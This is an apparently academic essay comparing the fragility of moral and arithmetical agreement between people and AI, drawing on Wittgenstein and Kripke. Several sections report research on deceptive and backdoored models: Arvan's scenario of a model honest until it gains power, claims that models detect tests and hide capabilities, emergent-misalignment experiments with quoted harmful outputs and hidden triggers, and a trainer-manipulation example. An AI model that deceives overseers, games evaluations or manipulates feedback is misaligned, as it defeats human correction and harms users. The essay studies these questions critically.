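The word "fragile" can refer to what fixes the content of a judgment or to how easily people's judgments drift apart, and agreement can be fragile in one sense but not the other. Only law and custom make the left the correct side of the road in Britain, and Parliament could change it, yet British drivers hardly ever disagree about which side to drive on. Two cheap clocks, by contrast, may differ by several minutes after a month, even though what time it is doesn't depend on either of them.

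The objection's first premise is most plausible as a claim about what gives words their meaning. Perhaps nobody would mean plus by "+" if people didn't train and correct one another. The third premise sounds more like a claim about whether judgments will drift. Someone could accept that a shared practice helps give "+" its meaning and still think that judgments about sums are as stable as British drivers' judgments that they should drive on the left. So the objection needs one reason to think that practice determines what moral words mean, and another to think that people's moral judgments and a machine's will diverge.

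### A doubt about every word

The quus argument gives no reason to think that moral words have less settled meanings than arithmetical ones, because the same doubt applies to "cruel" as to "+". Barman and colleagues hold that it applies to any linguistic expression, and they tested language models on addition partly because it has a clear procedure for checking answers.

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) make the same claim about any rule we give a machine. If we tell a machine to make people happy, it might paralyse their faces into smiles. If we then forbid that, it may find another reading we didn't foresee. They compare this with American football, where players once linked arms in a V-shaped wedge in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The rules didn't prohibit this or mention skill or flair, but the wedge was dangerous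 and dull to watch, so the sport outlawed it. Badea and Artus conclude that people apply rules in the light of values that no rule can fully state.

They also argue that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world. This seems right, and it helps explain why people worry more about machines misreading moral rules than the rules of chess. But this point concerns the consequences of misreading a rule, and it doesn't show that moral rules are any easier to misread.

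For someone who can count, a two-line definition fixes the sum of any two numbers, so no sum is a new kind of case. Our use of "cruel" may leave some cases open. Suppose a company switches off a chatbot that a lonely man has talked to every evening for years. People might know all the facts and still find that nothing in their previous use of the word determines whether this was cruel. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to very unfamiliar cases, though we still care how an AI system does it. If so, what fixes the content of moral judgments leaves more open than what fixes the content of sums, even if Kripke's skeptic is wrong.

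### What settles a dispute about a sum

If Jones and a machine disagree about 68 + 57, they can count bolts. If they disagree about a theorem, they can write out a proof and have a program check every step. But if they disagree about whether the father should have let his son lose his summer wages, they may already agree about the size of the fine, the father's savings and the weeks the boy worked. They can still imagine the boy's summer more fully or compare the case with others, but no count will show that either of them is wrong.

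People also have more to gain from stretching the meaning of moral words than of number words. A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both need the same arithmetic to keep their accounts. Even a grocer who overcharges has to know the right total. By contrast, when an employer and a worker argue about a fair wage, each does better if the other accepts his use of "fair". A company that sells an AI system may also profit if the system tells customers that the company's prices are fair.

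The largest difference between morals and arithmetic is that people already disagree with one another about morals. *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (Perez Escobar and Sarikaya, 2024) discusses the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid a collision. Most agreed that it should spare humans rather than animals, but one group of countries had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. Nobody expects groups of countries to differ in this way over the answer to 68 + 57.

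Disagreement among people limits how far a machine can agree with them. If people split 60 to 40 on a moral question, any machine that gives a definite answer will disagree with at least 40 percent of them. This disagreement is there from the start, so it isn't drift, and better training can't remove it. Human disagreement also makes the convergence argument less reassuring. If there are moral truths and a very able machine finds them, it will disagree with everyone who is wrong about them, which on some questions might be most of us.

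### How much moral practice a language model shares

According to the second premise, people and AI systems share less moral practice than arithmetical practice. This isn't obvious for recent language models. They learn from an enormous amount of text in which people praise, blame, make excuses and argue about what is fair, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. In arithmetic, by contrast, some models add by a left-to-right shortcut that schools don't teach, and GPT-5's accuracy depended on whether the number of digits was a multiple of three. Judged by how they work, these models seem further from us in arithmetic than in moral talk.

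Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was an early attempt to teach a machine moral judgment directly. They trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. It could tell that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news isn't. Human evaluators accepted up to 92.1 percent of its answers, against 52.3 percent for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training. But members of the public soon got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. Delphi shows that a machine can learn a lot from examples about how people judge ordinary acts and still go wrong in unusual cases that almost any person would find easy. It is an old model, so it doesn't show how reliable current systems are.

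Another difference between people and models, according to Barman and colleagues, is that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model taking a test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If Smith calls the father cruel, Jones can object, she can answer him, and both may change how they use the word. If a model gives the same answer in a test, the answer is only marked against that record.

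Seo and Thorson had already raised a similar point about training. They thought that models such as GPT-3, which learn from a fixed body of text, represent how people used language in the past. People's understanding of ethical rules changes through discussion, so a model's version may become outdated. They thought that to follow rules in the full sense, a system must use words in new contexts where others can question and correct it.

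Barman and colleagues' point applies to tests of arithmetic too, but it matters much less there. A table of sums from 1950 is as accurate today as it was then, whereas a 1950 record of judgments about hitting children would mislead a machine about what many people think now. So a record that nobody updates does make moral agreement more fragile than arithmetical agreement, in the sense of drift. This gives the second premise some support, but the fragility depends on how people build and use the machine. A company can collect new ratings every month, and users can object to an answer as soon as they read it, though the company decides whether their objections change later answers.

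Seo and Thorson don't rule out an AI system that takes part in a community's moral discussions, but they worry that thousands of copies of it might soon dominate those discussions, since it could reason much faster than people and anyone could easily copy it. The shared use of words such as "fair" might then shift towards whatever suited the machines. People and machines could agree about morals while both moved away from what people had previously cared about. Addition is unlikely to change in this way, because getting sums wrong has practical consequences, such as bolts made to the wrong size.

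*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses a related view from the philosophy of mind, that when we say people believe or want something, we partly shape how they will behave, because we teach them what people with that belief or desire do and hold them to it. Perhaps we could do the same with language models by bringing them into practices of instruction and correction. Friedman and Duede think we could only tell whether this had worked by watching how a model behaves across many different situations, partly because a person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A lawyer may treat her client as innocent in court but not at home, and to tell whether she believes it, we have to see what she does when the stakes change. Similarly, a model's right answers to a moral questionnaire don't show whether it would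 treat people decently when nobody had asked it a moral question.

### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

The American philosopher Marcus Arvan uses the rule-following problem to reach a much more drastic conclusion. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion piece for Scientific American, he calls alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, a fool's errand. He also summarises a proof that he had published in an academic journal.

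Arvan argues that language models are so large and complex that researchers have to infer what a model has learned from its answers and internal activity. Any such evidence fits a function we would be happy with, such as "tell humans the truth". It also fits a function on which the model tells the truth until a set moment when it gains power over us, and lies from then on. In Arvan's example, that moment is the first minute of 2026. There are infinitely many functions of the second kind, one for each possible date or condition. Arvan concludes that no test can reliably show that a model is aligned, and that misalignment is always far more probable. His date has passed without a machine gaining power over humanity, but he could choose a later one.

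The first part of this argument is a version of the quus problem in which the deviation starts at some future time, and it is correct as far as it goes. But it applies equally to Jones, to a pocket calculator, and to Arvan's own remedy. He thinks we can get adequately aligned behavior from AI systems only the way we get it from people, through police, military force and social practices that reward good conduct and punish bad. We believe these methods work because they have worked before. If past behavior is no evidence of what a machine will do next, it is also no evidence that deterrence will keep working.

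Arvan is wrong to infer "far more probable" from "infinitely many". Suppose we list all the time-limited functions and give the first a probability of half of 1 percent, the second a quarter of 1 percent, the third an eighth of 1 percent, and so on. Together they have a probability of 1 percent, which leaves 99 percent for telling the truth. We could choose numbers less favorable to truth-telling, but we can't give every function on an infinite list the same probability above zero, because the total would exceed 100 percent. So we can't work out how probable the rivals are from their number alone, without knowing how likely each one is.

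*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that arguments of this kind would also show that trained networks nearly always fail on new cases. Far more functions fit the training examples and then go wrong than fit them and continue correctly, yet networks often do continue correctly. Defenders reply that they don't mean to count every function equally, and that on any reasonable weighting of the possibilities, most of the goals a machine might acquire would differ from ours. That may be true, but it is a claim about how training shapes machines, and the quus example doesn't support it.

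Arvan has a better argument, which he doesn't separate from the proof. Quus is a strange function for Jones to have in mind because nothing about 57 would give him a reason to stop adding there. But someone could have a good reason to follow the rule "Be honest until you have power", just as an employee who wants to rob his firm has a good reason to behave well until someone gives him the key to the safe. Arvan says that language models can tell when researchers are testing them, give answers they predict will satisfy the researchers, and hide what they can do. Since no model has had power over humanity, no test has shown how one would behave in that position.

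A machine with a hidden goal would have a reason to depart from our moral judgments when doing so would harm us most. It might also give false sums, but we could easily check those. In this case moral agreement does look more fragile than arithmetical agreement, because a machine can gain by faking it and we have no quick way of finding out. How worried we should be depends on how likely machines are to have such goals, which we can't learn from a proof about functions.

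### What training on insecure code did

An experiment first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about how a model's conduct can shift. The researchers trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o further on a single narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the details and newer results.

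Researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with a program, each answered only with code that had a security hole in it, with no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests of the same kind. It also changed in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. When a user said she was bored, it suggested taking expired medicine. When another said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a killer. It asserted that AI systems should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the figure was about 50 percent.

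The 6,000 examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", but also broader ones, such as "harm the person you are helping". The model's answers to the other questions fit a broader rule much better, at least some of the time, though we might have expected it to learn the narrow one. In several controls, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the examples seemed to reveal mattered more than the code itself.

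Another version resembles the story of Wittgenstein's pupil. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue series of numbers, using continuations from a model they had instructed to be "evil and misaligned". These often contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers removed the instruction from the training examples, so the new model saw only numbers. It began to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions, especially when the questions had a format like that of the training examples. Models trained on number series from an ordinary assistant gave almost no misaligned answers.

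Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. The effect also appears in models that have not yet been trained as assistants, though Betley and colleagues had to put their questions to these models inside code, because the models answered everything with code. So the effect doesn't come only from one company's way of making its assistant polite.

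Some of the models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so a tester who never used the trigger would find nothing wrong. These models are real examples of something like Arvan's functions. But they behave this way because researchers trained them to, which is a reason to find out who trained a model and on what, rather than to assume that every model has a hidden trigger.

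These results give some support to the objection's second premise, since a few thousand examples undid much of a model's good behavior, but they also suggest that the model had learned a lot of our moral practice. Hidden security holes, expired pills, hired killers and the enslavement of humanity have little in common unless we describe them as harmful or wrong. If training on one of them brings out the others, the model seems to group them much as we do. Theo, the outsider who couldn't predict which acts people would call courageous, might not have grouped them this way. This isn't decisive, because it may be possible to define "things that harm people" in non-moral terms. Still, a creature that shared none of our moral distinctions would be unlikely to become so consistently bad by our standards.

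A model can therefore grasp moral distinctions without tending to act on them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI safety, contrasts this with clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers have trained small networks on such sums and found that their method involves arranging the numbers in a circle. The more pessimistic speaker says that with these sums a network has nothing to carry out beyond the knowledge itself, whereas a system could know exactly what a nice person would do and do something else. His opponent replies that we needn't care whether an actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. The experiments with insecure code show that a model can stop staying in character after a small amount of further training on an apparently unrelated task.

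This makes moral agreement more fragile for a reason unrelated to the meaning of "cruel". When Jones and a calculator agree that 68 + 57 is 125, he needs only the answer from the calculator. When he and a machine agree that it would be cruel to mock a boy who stammers, he also needs the machine not to mock the boy. However, showing that moral conduct is easier to disturb than arithmetic would require a comparable experiment, in which researchers trained a model on a few thousand wrong sums of one sort and looked for mistakes in the rest of its arithmetic. The effect of position markers on a small model's long additions already suggests that a model's arithmetical habits can change quite easily too.

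### Showing machines how people follow rules

Perez Escobar and Sarikaya think that Wittgenstein can help with the practical problem of getting machines to do what people expect. They are not concerned with whether machines think or have values. A calculator that divides when asked for 3 + 3 is misaligned in their sense. They hold that rules never fully determine how people should apply them, and that people apply them in the same way because they share a psychology, social groups and a culture. Machines lack this background, so they follow instructions mechanically and sometimes do things that nobody wanted.

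Better instructions can't prevent every misunderstanding. If a machine told to pack as many oranges as possible into a crate squashes them, we can add a rule against squashing. But we can't list every exception in advance, and people from different backgrounds may still expect different things from the same list. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya therefore recommend showing machines how people carry out commands in many situations, along with information about who those people are. In one version, the machine watches two people who understand each other. In another, it tries things out and trainers tell it only whether the result was satisfactory. A third uses different programs for people with different backgrounds.

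They admit that none of this settles what to do in a new kind of situation. Suppose each player in a chess tournament has a minute to move, and one player knocks over some pieces and puts them back. The rules don't tell us whether the time she spent doing this counts towards her minute, but people can usually talk it over and agree on something sensible. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya think that machines can't improvise like this.

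Their contrast between flexible people and mechanical machines suits an ordinary computer program better than a language model. A language model learns from text by people who had a psychology, friends and a culture, and its answers reflect all three. Their proposal has a different problem, which is that examples lead a learner to agree with us only if it tends to extend them as we do. The 6,000 insecure programs show that even people who choose the examples themselves can be badly surprised by how a model extends them. The third version would also leave disagreement between people unresolved. If Jones and Smith each had a program that shared their view of the father, they would still disagree with each other.

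Abram Demski's 2020 research proposal *Learning Normativity* begins with children learning a language. A child hears many mistakes, yet she learns to tell correct usage from what people happen to say. A language model that only imitates text learns to reproduce the mistakes as well. Demski also thinks norms result from a complex negotiation between people, so a machine can't find them by working out what one person wants.

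Demski proposes that a machine should treat any piece of human feedback as possibly wrong, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback. Suppose a trainer gives high marks to answers that flatter her. She may later notice this and tell the machine not to rely on her marks when an answer praises her. If the machine defined a good answer as whatever gets high marks, it would have no reason to follow this instruction, and manipulating her would count as a way to improve. Wittgenstein rejected a similar idea about sums when he denied that human agreement decides what is true and false. Demski wants the machine to treat approval as evidence of what is right, so that it can also learn when the evidence is bad.

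This brings back the regress from "count" to "quount", since the machine could misunderstand each correction, and then the correction of that correction. Demski accepts that no level of feedback is perfect. He wants a system that people can correct at whatever level they notice a mistake, which is much closer to a continuing practice than a benchmark is. Some readers of his proposal doubted that people can give reliable feedback about feedback about feedback, because people often overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case. These readers also thought that a machine might not need so many levels, and that starting with a decent idea of what being helpful involves may be enough.

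Demski's proposal seems to suit morals better than arithmetic. Someone teaching a machine to add rarely has to correct her own corrections, because she can recount. People arguing about what is cruel often do, when they say that an objection was unfair or that they judged too quickly. But Smith would still tell a machine trained this way that the father was cruel, Jones would tell it that he wasn't, and Demski's method doesn't specify whose judgment the machine should follow.
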